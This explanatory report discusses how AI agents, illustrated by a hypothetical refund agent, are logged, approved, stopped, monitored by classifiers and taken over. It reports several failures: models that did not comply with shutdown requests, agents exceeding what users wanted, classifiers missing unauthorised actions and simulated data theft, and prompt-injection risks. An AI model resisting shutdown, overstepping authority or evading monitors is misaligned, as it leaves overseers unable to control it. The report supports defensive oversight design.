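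Stated reasoning is still useful as a lead. If the refund agent writes that it is retrying because of an error message, the clerk knows where to look first. But if the agent does not mention a customer's threat to leave a bad review, she cannot conclude that the threat had no effect.

A causal explanation is a claim about what would have happened without the cause. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that neither a person nor an AI model can establish such a claim by labelling finished logs. To test whether the error message caused the second payment, the shop would have to restore the agent, the queue and a simulated bank to their state just after the first payment. It would then replace the error message with a confirmation, leave everything else the same and let the agent continue. Since a model can respond differently to identical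 input, the shop should run both versions several times and compare how often the agent pays twice.

This requires a saved state that software can restart from, which an ordinary log does not contain. Studies of agent failures rarely restore such a state and continue the same agent. Two AI coders reviewed 41 of these studies for the same paper. One found a single study that did this, and the other found three.

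### Can a reader find the step that went wrong?

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark that tests how much a reader can learn from a finished log. It contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, the reader has to name the agent responsible and the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

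Three experts marked the correct answers by studying the logs and, where necessary, visiting the websites that an agent had used. They spent about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations. They judged carefully what would have happened, but did not do the reruns that a causal explanation needs.

Zhang and colleagues then had a language model, GPT-4o, search the logs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step until it flagged a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. Going step by step found the exact step most often, but only 14.2% of the time on average, compared with about 11.6% for choosing a step at random. Reading the whole log identified the responsible agent most often, 53.5% of the time. For logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found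 the exact step.

A much simpler program can match GPT-4o on some of these logs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) scored each step for error messages, repetition and drift from the task. On the 58 logs from a hand-built system, the highest-scoring step was the right one 17.2% of the time, the same rate as GPT-4o in that study.

Newer methods improve on this partly by reorganising the log. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) turns it into a map of which earlier results each step used. An AI model then follows the map backwards from the failure and opens the original entries when it needs them. Just grouping consecutive steps by the same agent, without adding any information, raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 20.6% to 48.4% on logs from automatically generated systems.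 The stronger Claude Opus 5 gained only 2.4 percentage points, which suggests that it could already work out much of the structure from the raw log.

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, also trace errors through a graph of dependencies. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, instead train a small program on labelled failures to recognise the wording of a faulty step. The results depend heavily on where the failures come from:

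| Method | Failures | Origin of the errors | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, step by step | Who&When | The agents' own | 14.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, automatically generated systems | The agents' own | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, hand-built system | The agents' own | 29.3% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all 184 | The agents' own | 52.7% |
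| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, 300 logs | Inserted by researchers | 80.3% |
| Duan and colleagues | Who&When Pro, 6,257 logs | Inserted by researchers | 90.9% |
| Duan and colleagues | TraceElephant, 218 logs | The agents' own | 27.1% |

Who&When Pro is a larger, later benchmark. *ReCast* (2026) explains that its creators inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. This gives the correct answers a firmer causal basis than the experts' judgements, but it also seems to make the errors easier to find. When Deng and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 whole logs from both benchmarks, without using their own method, it found the exact step in 17.9% of the Who&When logs and 69.7% of the Who&When Pro logs. A result of 90% on inserted errors is therefore weak evidence of how well a method finds the mistakes agents make by themselves.

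On those mistakes, the best methods now find the exact step about half the time, and less often in the harder collections. That is a large improvement since 2025. A clerk may not need the exact step, and Deng and colleagues' method came within three steps of it in 71.7% of the Who&When logs. But if the manager wants to know which agent caused a loss, being off by a step or two can mean blaming the wrong one, and the method named the right agent only 72.3% of the time.

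In TRAIL, another benchmark from 2025, the task is to find every error in a trace instead of one decisive step. According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), some traces come from a group of agents doing online research, and others, which are much longer, come from a single agent fixing software. On the strictest measure, a method must give both the location and the type of an error that human annotators marked. The best model in the original TRAIL paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

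*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) improved on this with Sauron, an AI investigator that searches a trace over several sessions. On the research traces, Sauron, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, beat the best comparison method by 19 percentage points on the strictest measure. It cost two to three times as much to run.

### Logs without approvals or timestamps

These tests measure what a reader can find in a trace. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trace contains enough information to enforce a rule. They replayed recorded runs from three agent-safety benchmarks through a program that checks sequences of events. One rule barred an agent from deleting anything without earlier approval, and similar rules covered payments, messages and device settings.

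The logs rarely contained the information needed to check the rules. Explicit approvals appeared in none of 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, 6 of 483 from STAC and 2 of 571 from R-Judge. None of these runs had real timestamps, so a rule such as "no export more than 24 hours after consent" was impossible to check. Because approvals were so rarely recorded, the rule "no payment without approval" flagged every payment. On AgentDojo's GPT-4o runs, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. In the banking tasks, they flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs.

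Better logging alone would not have fixed AgentDojo, because each run contains only one message from the user, who states the task and then cannot approve anything. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose agents have to ask before they change a booking or an order, and found that the user gave permission before the change in 52.5% of them. The shop's night shift resembles AgentDojo, because an approval field will stay empty if nobody is there to approve a payment.

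The figures show which missing fields matter, but not how often companies record approvals, because all four collections come from benchmarks. When the researchers added the recipient to a bare list of banking actions, their rules flagged 24% of harmless runs, down from 44%, and detected 70.0% of attacks, down from 79.2%.

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event: timestamp, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval number, session number, state before, state after and trust domain (how far the system trusts the source). They point out that the harness has all this information when it calls a tool. They also found that the harness should trust information only if it can match that information to a request the agent made. Otherwise, the log can contain text that is falsely labelled with the wrong origin. The twelve fields resemble those in the refund entry,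 but do not include the model version or what the approver saw.

### Recording information as it moves

A complete log of tool calls can still omit the origin of a mistake. Suppose a customer writes that she wants store credit instead of money. Before the agent handles her request, the harness summarizes the conversation to save space and leaves out this preference. The log then shows a correct call to the payment tool, but not why the agent ignored what she wanted.

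Shah and Kathrotia designed their audit system for this problem. They divide an agent's information into four stores. The working context is what the model can see now, and the session history is the full transcript of the run. Persistent memory lasts from one run to the next. The environment is everything the agent acts on, such as the shop's orders and the bank. Information can go wrong whenever the harness moves it between stores, so the design places a record and a check at eight transfers:

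| Transfer | What could go wrong at the refund desk | What the harness records |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent treats text in a customer's email as an instruction from the shop | Source of the text and how far to trust it |
| Context assembly | The harness loads an old version of the refund rules | Hashes of the rules, tool descriptions and memories |
| Compaction | A summary drops the request for store credit | Which order numbers and constraints it kept or dropped |
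| Memory write | The agent saves a customer's false claim as a fact | Source of the claim and whether anyone verified it |
| Consolidation | The harness merges two notes and loses the warning that one was a guess | Original notes and how much authority each had |
| Action | The agent uses one approval for two payments | Tool, arguments, time, approval and number of uses |
| Rollback | The harness restores the queue but leaves cached data from the cancelled step | Which saved state it restored in each store |
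| Delegation | A second agent receives permission to pay when it only needs to look up orders | Task, permissions and the result it returned |

Other researchers have measured some of these failures. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which programs that shorten an agent's context kept 17% of the user's constraints on average. In another test, 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system lost the limits on how far the agent could rely on a memory.

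Ordinary code can do most of the checks, for instance by comparing the order numbers before and after compaction. Detecting whether a summary has changed a constraint by paraphrasing it requires a language model.

Shah and Kathrotia tested the design on 240 runs, half of them with a deliberate fault, with 20 runs for each of six families of faults. The full records led to the right step in 98.3% of the faulty runs, against 16.7% for a log of tool calls and 10.8% for a common format that records the stages of a run. Removing the links that show where each piece of information came from lowered the design's success rate to 48.3%, a larger drop than from removing any other group of fields. The full design raised no false alarms in the 120 harmless runs.

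These results show that the records can reveal the faults they were designed for. However, the researchers chose faults that occur at the transfers their system records, and they ran the tests in a controlled setting rather than with live models in a business. There is reason to expect lower figures in practice, given the difference between inserted and natural errors in the other benchmarks. The comparison with tool-call logs is more convincing, because nobody can trace a lost constraint using a log that omits the summary where it was lost.

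### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require logging for high-risk AI, which includes systems that assess job applicants or people's creditworthiness. An agent that handles shoe refunds would probably fall outside this category.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. For most systems the article does not list specific fields, but logs of remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, must include the time of each use, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

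Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their name, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, especially data protection laws, may set a different period.

The EU has postponed these duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

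A company could keep logs for the six-month minimum and still be unable to explain a decision, because the Act does not generally require a copy of what an approver saw or a saved state for a rerun. Six months may also be too short if an agent's memory lasts longer. If the refund agent saves a false claim in January and acts on it in September, the log of how it learned the claim may no longer exist.

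### Privacy, cost and too much to read

Keeping more records creates privacy risks. The refund log contains customers' names, emails and bank details, and may include private reasons for returning shoes. It also shows how quickly the clerk approves each request, which her employer could use to monitor her.

The shop can reduce this risk by storing the log separately from the content. Shah and Kathrotia propose short entries that contain hashes and labels, with the full text in an encrypted store or one that few people can open. Because the chain depends on an email's hash rather than the email itself, the shop can later delete the email without breaking the chain. An ordinary hash does not hide a bank account number well, because someone could hash every likely number until one matched. The design therefore uses keyed hashes for identifiers, which nobody can test this way without a secret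 key.

Once the email is deleted, the manager can still use the hash to confirm that a copy from elsewhere is genuine, but can't recover what the customer wrote from it. Shah and Kathrotia would therefore keep any part of a transcript that contributed to the agent's memory for as long as that memory exists. A shop that wants to delete that part sooner would have to delete the memory too.

Storage and delay are weaker objections, at least for text. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests, an entry took up 524 bytes on average, and the ordinary checks typically delayed each transfer by less than a tenth of a millisecond. If every refund involved ten transfers, 400 refunds a night would produce about 2 megabytes of records. Screenshots take up far more space, so an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen could need hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes for a thousand transfers. Checks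 that use a language model also cost money every time they run.

Someone also has to read the records, which can be long. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a collection of long agent runs, the median run has between 51 and 257.5 steps, depending on the type of task. The median distance from the original error to the end of the run is between 24 and 186 steps, so a reviewer who read only the last few steps would usually miss the error.

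Tests suggest that a reader can skip most of a trace if the software selects the right parts. The investigator in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* normally asks limited questions about a trace. Giving it the entire trace raised its accuracy score by only 0.01 and tripled the cost. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and selects the steps that contributed to it. It found the exact step slightly more often than the most accurate of ten earlier methods in each test, while processing 66% to 90% less text. These readers were AI models, so the figures do not measure how well a human reader would do.

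Like the agent's own summaries, a summary for the clerk can leave out a constraint, so it should link every claim to the original entry. For the nine duplicates, it might show one line per customer with both payments, the bank's error message and a link to the full record.

The shop also has to decide what to keep before it knows what will go wrong. It could keep the short entries for every refund, and the full content for large payments, errors, retries and a random sample of the rest. A rule based only on the amount would have discarded the full content for the €45 duplicates, but the retry rule would have kept it.

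## How stopping, approval and takeover are built, and how they fail in tests

The shop's retry rule determines which refunds are logged in full, but it could also be used to hold back payments. If the agent tried to pay again after an error, the harness would wait for the clerk's approval. On the night the bank was slow, this would have prevented all nine duplicates if the clerk had checked the bank's list before answering and the harness had followed her decision.

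### From proposal to payment

An approval is a sequence of five events:

1. The agent proposes an action by writing a tool call, such as a €120 payment to one customer for order 5512.
2. The harness recognises that the call needs approval and stores it instead of sending it.
3. The harness shows the clerk the call and the information she needs to judge it.
4. The clerk allows or refuses the call, and the harness records her decision.
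5. If she allowed it, the harness sends the stored call to the bank. If she refused, it discards the call and informs the agent.

The approval must apply only to the exact action the clerk saw. If the harness records only "refund approved" and lets the agent write the call again, the new call may have a different amount or bank account. A safer harness sends the stored call itself, or compares the new call with the approved one and asks again if any detail differs. It also marks the approval as used. The approval should lapse if the facts change, for instance if a colleague refunds order 5512 by hand while the request is waiting.

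Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested whether decisions to approve or refuse an action control what happens next. They set two requirements for an approval system. A refused action must not happen, even if it is later reversed, and an approved action must happen within a set number of turns, as long as it is still possible and its conditions still hold. The actions still due are those that the latest decision allows and that have not yet been done. The researchers checked both requirements in the records of simulated businesses instead of relying on the agent's closing message.

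They looked for failures at three layers: the model that chooses the action, the runtime that pauses and resumes the agent (part of the harness), and the workflow that connects the decision to its effect.

| Layer | Test | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 3,300 episodes with an approval | 68 left approved work unfinished (2.1%) |
| Model | 300 episodes with a refusal | No refused action went ahead |
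| Runtime: CrewAI | 672 approvals, with a pause and restart | 336 approved actions never happened (50%) |
| Runtime: Google ADK | 9 cases with two approvals in one reply | One of the two actions never happened in all 9 |
| Workflow: n8n | 59 refusals | 4 refused actions went ahead (6.8%) |

The 3,300 episodes tested only the models: GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each handled customer-service tasks based on τ-bench. GPT-6.1-Sol accounted for 44 of the 68 unfinished episodes. The researchers also ran a separate set of 300 cases, each once with an approval and once with a refusal, and the models left seven of the approved cases unfinished. In one, GPT-6.1-Sol cancelled the first order, then asked again about a second cancellation the user had already approved. Not every unfinished case was a mistake, since in another the model had found a price difference and asked the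 user to confirm it.

A model can respect a refusal by leaving something alone, but to carry out an approved action it has to remember the target and any remaining work through the rest of the conversation. Deng, Lu and colleagues therefore added a ledger of approved and completed work to the prompt. On a random subset of 30 tasks, GPT-6.1-Sol finished 150 of 150 episodes with the ledger and 142 of 150 without it. The gain came from too few tasks to rule out chance.

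The runtimes failed more often, although they had recorded the decisions correctly. CrewAI, a framework for building and running agents, saved both the approval and the business data when it paused. But after the restart, it did not reschedule the approved step if that step was on certain parallel or branching paths. Repairing the scheduling code raised completion to 672 out of 672 runs. The researchers repeatedly sent the same 42 tasks through these paths, so the 50% rate is not what to expect in ordinary use.

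Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lost an action when the user approved two parallel requests in a single reply, but not when the user answered each request separately. With this fault, the clerk at 5 a.m. might approve the cancellation of two duplicate payments and see both approvals in the log, while the bank still collected one of the payments at 6. Two other frameworks, OpenAI Agents SDK and LangGraph, lost no approved actions in comparable tests.

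A third runtime, Agno, sometimes acted on an approval that was no longer valid. In one test, a user approved a bank transfer on condition that a reserve remained in the account. Another payment then reduced the balance, but the transfer still went ahead. In another test, the user withdrew approval for a transfer in a new message, but Agno carried out the transfer before it processed the message. Both failures occurred in all four episodes with each model. A harness therefore has to cancel the stored request when the user withdraws approval, because a withdrawal that is only added to the conversation may be processed too late.

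The cases where a user's refusal failed outright were all in n8n, a tool for connecting apps into automated workflows. Three of the four faulty workflows had an approval step but never checked the answer, so they sent a customer reply, queued a video for production or published a social media post whichever button the user pressed. The fourth followed its rejection path but then wrote "Approved" in the status field. An auditor who only checked for an approval step would have passed all four.

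Deng, Lu and colleagues chose cases likely to expose faults, so their percentages do not measure how often approvals fail in businesses. The results do show that approvals can fail even when the model behaves well. Before relying on approvals, the shop could connect its agent to a copy of the payment system, approve one refund and refuse another, and check which payments appear.

### Following a stop order through the system

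Suppose the clerk presses stop at 2:15 a.m. The refund agent has by now started a second agent, which asks the warehouse about returned parcels, and has scheduled its confirmation emails for 7 a.m. Work can continue in five places:

| Place | What may continue after the clerk presses stop | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It writes further payment orders | The harness stops sending it requests |
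| Harness | It carries out tool calls it has already received | It rejects new calls and discards those still waiting |
| Second agent | It continues its own task | The first harness passes on the stop order, or the clerk stops the second agent separately |
| Scheduled jobs | The emails go out at 7 | The scheduler suspends every job the agent created |
| Outside services | The bank processes orders it has accepted | The clerk sends the bank a cancellation |

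Telling the model to stop is the least reliable method, since none of the seven models that Biyani and colleagues tested complied in every scenario. If the harness rejects all new tool calls, it does not matter what the model writes, but this protects the shop only if the agent cannot bypass the harness.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore recommends additional ways to cut an agent off. In August 2026 it warned that agents may discover weaknesses in the technical controls around them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. It said organisations should be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by restricting its network access and its connection to the servers that run the model. Cutting off the model prevents the agent from choosing another action, but the harness may still finish the calls it already has.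 Cutting off network access as well stops those calls from reaching the bank, but payments that the bank has already accepted will go ahead.

Revoking the agent's credentials stops it even if the harness is faulty, because the bank then rejects its requests. This works best if the agent has its own account, since revoking a login it shares with the clerk also locks her out just as she needs to cancel payments. The NCSC's list of credentials that can extend the damage includes API keys (passwords for software), permissions granted through other services, and sessions that are already logged in. Changing a password may leave one of these working.

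Short-lived credentials limit the damage even when nobody notices a problem. If the agent's access expires every 15 minutes and something outside the agent must renew it, an agent that the harness has lost track of can keep making payments for at most 15 minutes. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, security researcher Jim Sherlock recommends this kind of time limit so that agents do not run indefinitely. The article also raises the question of whether the vendor or the company's own head of IT has the authority to stop an agent that is part of the company's software. The shop has to settle this beforehand, because the clerk on duty at 2:15 a.m. may not have permission to close the refund desk, even with a button to do it.

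An immediate stop can also cause problems if it interrupts a payment halfway through. The designer can reduce this risk by marking safe stopping points, such as the moment after the harness has recorded one refund and before it begins the next. The clerk might then have two buttons, one that lets the current refund finish and one that aborts it and marks it for checking. The first avoids leaving a refund half-finished, but it only works quickly if safe stopping points are close together. If the agent pays refunds in groups of 50 with no safe point within a group, the clerk may have to wait for 49 more payments.

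Stopping an agent does not recall a payment order it has already sent. In a hypothetical example from a Gulf News opinion article, a business that stops its payment agent still has to find out whether each payment is pending, is complete or can be cancelled. The shop's log may record that the agent stopped at 2:15:00, while the bank accepted a payment at 2:14:59 and will collect it at 6. Before restarting the agent, the clerk has to deal with that payment and the emails due at 7.

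### Sixty seconds against nine

Whether a stop comes in time depends on five delays. Somebody or something has to detect the problem, notify a person, give her time to understand it and let her issue an order, which then has to take effect. She succeeds only if

*t*(detect) + *t*(notify) + *t*(understand) + *t*(order) + *t*(take effect) < *W*

where *W* is the window to intervene. Because the window opens at the first sign of a problem, the time to detect it counts against her too. Here is an invented example of a fast response:

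| Stage | Time | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 10 seconds | An alarm on the request itself |
| Notify | 5 seconds | An alert that interrupts other work |
| Understand | 30 seconds | A short summary linked to the trace |
| Order | 5 seconds | One button, with authority settled beforehand |
| Take effect | 10 seconds | A stop in the harness and frequent safe stopping points |
| Total | 60 seconds | |

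Suppose an agent starts a command that will permanently delete the shop's order records in nine seconds. The person in this example would still be waiting for the alarm when the deletion finished. Training her to decide faster would not help, because the other four stages already take 30 seconds. Only a safeguard set up beforehand can prevent the loss, such as an account without permission to delete records, an automatic check that blocks the command, or a delay before it runs.

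If the alarm goes off as soon as the agent requests the deletion, the harness needs to hold the command for a little over 51 seconds. Together with the nine seconds the deletion takes, that gives the person the minute she needs. The delay would be useless if she learned of the problem only when the records were missing, so it needs either an alarm triggered by the request or a person who has to confirm it.

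A 60-second response is much more useful against a long series of actions than against a single one. Suppose an agent makes 400 wrong payments, one after another, at nine seconds each. When the stop takes effect, six payments are complete and a seventh is under way, so the stop prevents the remaining 393. The number prevented also depends on what triggers the alarm. IT Brew reports a recommendation to route an agent's calls through a gateway that looks for sudden increases in activity, unusually large data transfers and repeated refusals. Nine scattered duplicates among 400 refunds might not trigger any of these checks.

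If stopping the agent does little harm, the person can also stop it before she understands the problem. This would cut the example from 60 seconds to 30. OpenAI uses a slower version of this for its most severe monitoring alerts, according to the Gulf News article. The company says it should pause the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. This keeps an agent from running all night if nobody answers the alert, but 30 minutes is far too long for an action that takes nine seconds. After a series of incidents in summer 2026, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer at the NCSC, also warned that relying on detection after the fact would not be enough.

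### Replacing the approver with a classifier

A company can also respond faster by having software decide. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks the user before it changes a file or runs a command. Its auto mode passes most of these decisions to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a series of filters. Actions that only read or search files go ahead at once. Changes to files inside the user's project also go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and the creation of other agents, goes to the classifier. A separate program scans each tool's results for hidden instructions and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

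The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of those calls. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removes the results because they might contain an attacker's instructions. The classifier therefore sometimes lacks facts it needs. For example, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up.

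A fast first stage flags anything that might be dangerous, and a second stage considers the flagged actions more carefully. Anthropic published these results:

| Version | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 actions) | Unauthorised actions missed (52 actions) | Simulated data theft missed (1,000 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

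The 52 unauthorised actions came from real sessions in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the measured miss rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. The sample contains only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. The classifier in these tests ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer a current model.

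In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's shared history. This is another instance of the binding problem, because the classifier applies a real approval to an action that the approval did not cover.

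When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three consecutive denials or 20 in total, the system stops the model and asks the user to decide. If the agent is running without a screen for asking the user, the system ends the process instead. Anthropic's original announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also states that an agent that keeps attempting blocked actions will eventually trigger a permission prompt.

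The limits reduce the number of interruptions. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the classifier would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and let nearly two through. It would also block 40 harmless ones. If every block went to the user, five out of six would be false alarms, and she would soon learn to click "allow". At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach the total of 20 denials through false alarms alone.

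However, the limits count only actions that the classifier blocks. They can stop an agent that keeps looking for a way round a refusal, but not one whose first dangerous action gets through. One such miss would be enough for the nine-second deletion, so the shop would still need an account without permission to delete its records.

Auto mode also checks work that the agent gives to a second agent. The classifier reviews the task before the second agent starts, because afterwards the first agent's instruction looks like a request from the user. When the second agent returns its results, the classifier reviews everything that agent did, but it can only add a warning because the actions have already happened.

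Anthropic recommends auto mode mainly to people who would otherwise turn off all permission checks. It does not consider the classifier a replacement for careful human review of important systems. But it reports that users accept 93% of manual prompts, and that people who have to approve many actions pay less attention over time.

### Shared plans, a live browser and the return of control

When auto mode stops and hands control to the user, she may have to do part of the task herself. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system for supervising an agent that uses a browser, is built around such takeovers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

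The agent proposes a plan as a list of steps, which the user can edit before the agent acts. If she wants museum tickets, for instance, she can tell the agent to prefer the museums' own websites over other sellers. The agent then carries out the plan in a live browser that she can watch. Next to the browser, a text trace describes each action and links it to a screenshot. She can take over the browser at any time, and the agent must ask her before taking an irreversible action, such as paying for the tickets.

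The shared plan makes a takeover easier because it shows the user which steps the agent treats as completed. The shared browser lets her continue in the agent's session, with the same shopping basket and open pages, so she does not have to rebuild them on her own computer. The clerk at the shoe shop had no such access when only the agent could log in to the payment system.

OpenAI's Operator, an earlier browser agent, also let users take direct control of its browser. On sensitive sites such as banks and email, it had a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise the agent. Feng and colleagues explain that Operator normally took regular screenshots but paused them in watch mode. This keeps bank details from being copied unnecessarily, but it also means there are no screenshots where a mistake might do the most harm. They also point out that requiring users to watch does not ensure that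 they pay attention.

Besides the plan and the browser, the person taking over needs to know which actions are still under way, which approvals remain valid, what other agents are doing and when the next deadline is. She should also be able to compare the trace with the actual state of the task. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

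While the user is in control, the harness has to prevent the agent from clicking in the same browser. When she hands the task back, the harness should show the agent what she did, reread the page and compare the result with the plan. If the clerk pays a customer by hand during the takeover, an approval from before the takeover to pay that customer should no longer be valid, even though nobody withdrew it. The failures in CrewAI and Agno suggest that designers should test how the agent resumes work as thoroughly as they test the takeover.

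Handing work from one agent to another carries a similar risk. Deng, Lu and colleagues had an agent pass approved work to a specialist agent, along with an earlier refusal that still applied. The agents left out approved work in seven of 16 episodes with Claude Haiku 5.5, a count that includes control runs, and in none with GPT-6.1-Sol. The test procedure differed between the models, so the figures don't rank them fairly, but they show that an approval can be lost at a handoff without anyone refusing the work.

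### What a checkpoint can restore

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state, and a rollback returns the system to it. If an agent edits code in an isolated folder, a rollback can undo nearly everything it did. The refund agent's work is harder to roll back because it is spread over systems that different organisations control.

A rollback that restores only part of a system can cause the error it was meant to repair. Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint at 2 a.m., the agent pays 20 refunds, and the clerk then restores the checkpoint. The agent's memory and the queue return to their 2 a.m. state, but the bank's list does not. All 20 requests now look unpaid, and the agent will pay them again when it restarts.

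One protection is for the harness to assign each refund a unique payment reference before the first attempt and reuse it for every retry, so that the bank rejects any duplicate. The harness has to store these references outside the checkpoint, or it may create new ones after the rollback. This would have prevented the nine duplicates, but the agent would still have misunderstood the error messages.

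If the shop cannot restore the earlier state, it may be able to take a second action that compensates for the first:

| Action | Possible remedy | What remains | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a file under version control | Restore the earlier version | The record of the change | Review afterwards |
| Order a payment that the bank has not collected | Cancel it | Any message about the payment | A delay long enough to check it |
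| Send money instantly | Ask for it back | The loss, if the customer refuses | A limit or prior approval |
| Send a wrong email | Send a correction | The customer has read the first email | Prior approval for sensitive messages |
| Send private data to a stranger | Ask the recipient to delete it | The stranger may have copied it | No access to the data or the outside address |

The further down the table an action is, the less the shop can rely on stopping the agent afterwards. Editing a thousand files unattended could do less lasting harm than sending one message to the wrong person. Auto mode reflects this difference by letting the agent edit files within the project without a classifier check, while its default rules block mass deletion of cloud storage and the sending of internal data to outsiders.

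A checkpoint also has to come from before the error. If the agent saves a false note at 1 a.m. and first acts on it at 2:10, restoring the 2 a.m. checkpoint brings the note back. The clerk needs the trace to find a checkpoint from before 1 a.m., and restoring that one will also discard correct work done between the two checkpoints.

### What laws, standards and agencies ask of designers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. These duties will not apply before December 2027. The article does not set a maximum response time, and its requirement that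 output be reversible is hard to meet when the output is an instant payment.

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on controllability, describes the mechanics in more detail. Besides the safe state and the two halves of a control transfer, it covers the cost of a transfer, how to handle uncertainty during one, and ways to check that the controls work. It is not a law, but a customer could write it into a contract.

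The NCSC's August advice deals more directly with AI agents. The NCSC recommends that organisations name the people responsible for an agent, monitor it in real time and be able to "pull the plug" quickly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. It also warns against relying only on the safeguards built into a model or an agent framework. The faults in CrewAI, Google ADK and Agno support that warning. The NCSC is preparing formal guidance to replace this interim advice.

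An organisation can also decide not to use an agent. The shoe shop, for example, could leave refunds until the morning. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, suggests considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It would apply to systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act, with fines of up to $20 million a day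 for violating the order.

The bill would also have the government consider milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or moving a service to a backup. Lieu, the Democratic congressman who sponsors the bill, argues that the government needs such options, citing a June 2026 directive that led to two Anthropic models going offline, with no intermediate step available. A backup would also help the shoe shop, whose refund desk would stop working if the government shut down the model behind it.

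Lieu and his Republican colleague Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, according to Lieu's office (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). At the end of August, PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* page listed it as H.R. 9917 and in committee, so it was not law. IT Brew mentions a Senate proposal from September for an "emergency button".

Even if Congress passed the bill, it would not solve the clerk's problem, because shutting down a model at the company that runs it would not cancel the 7 a.m. emails or the payments already at the bank. The bill's provision for auditing a shutdown also applies only after the government has ordered one and the company has confirmed it, so a company could discover in an emergency that its switch does not work.

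The Act, the standard, the NCSC's advice and the bill describe what a stop should achieve, but do not show that a particular stop works. Deng, Lu and colleagues tested approvals, Anthropic tested its classifier, and Biyani and colleagues tested whether models comply with shutdown requests. Each test covers part of the process by which a person's decision takes effect.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes testing the whole shutdown process with a "stand-down drill". An organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped and can no longer access its systems. The article recommends running the drill while several agents are working together, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do as a group. It also recommends running the drill before giving agents any access, which in practice means using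 test systems first.

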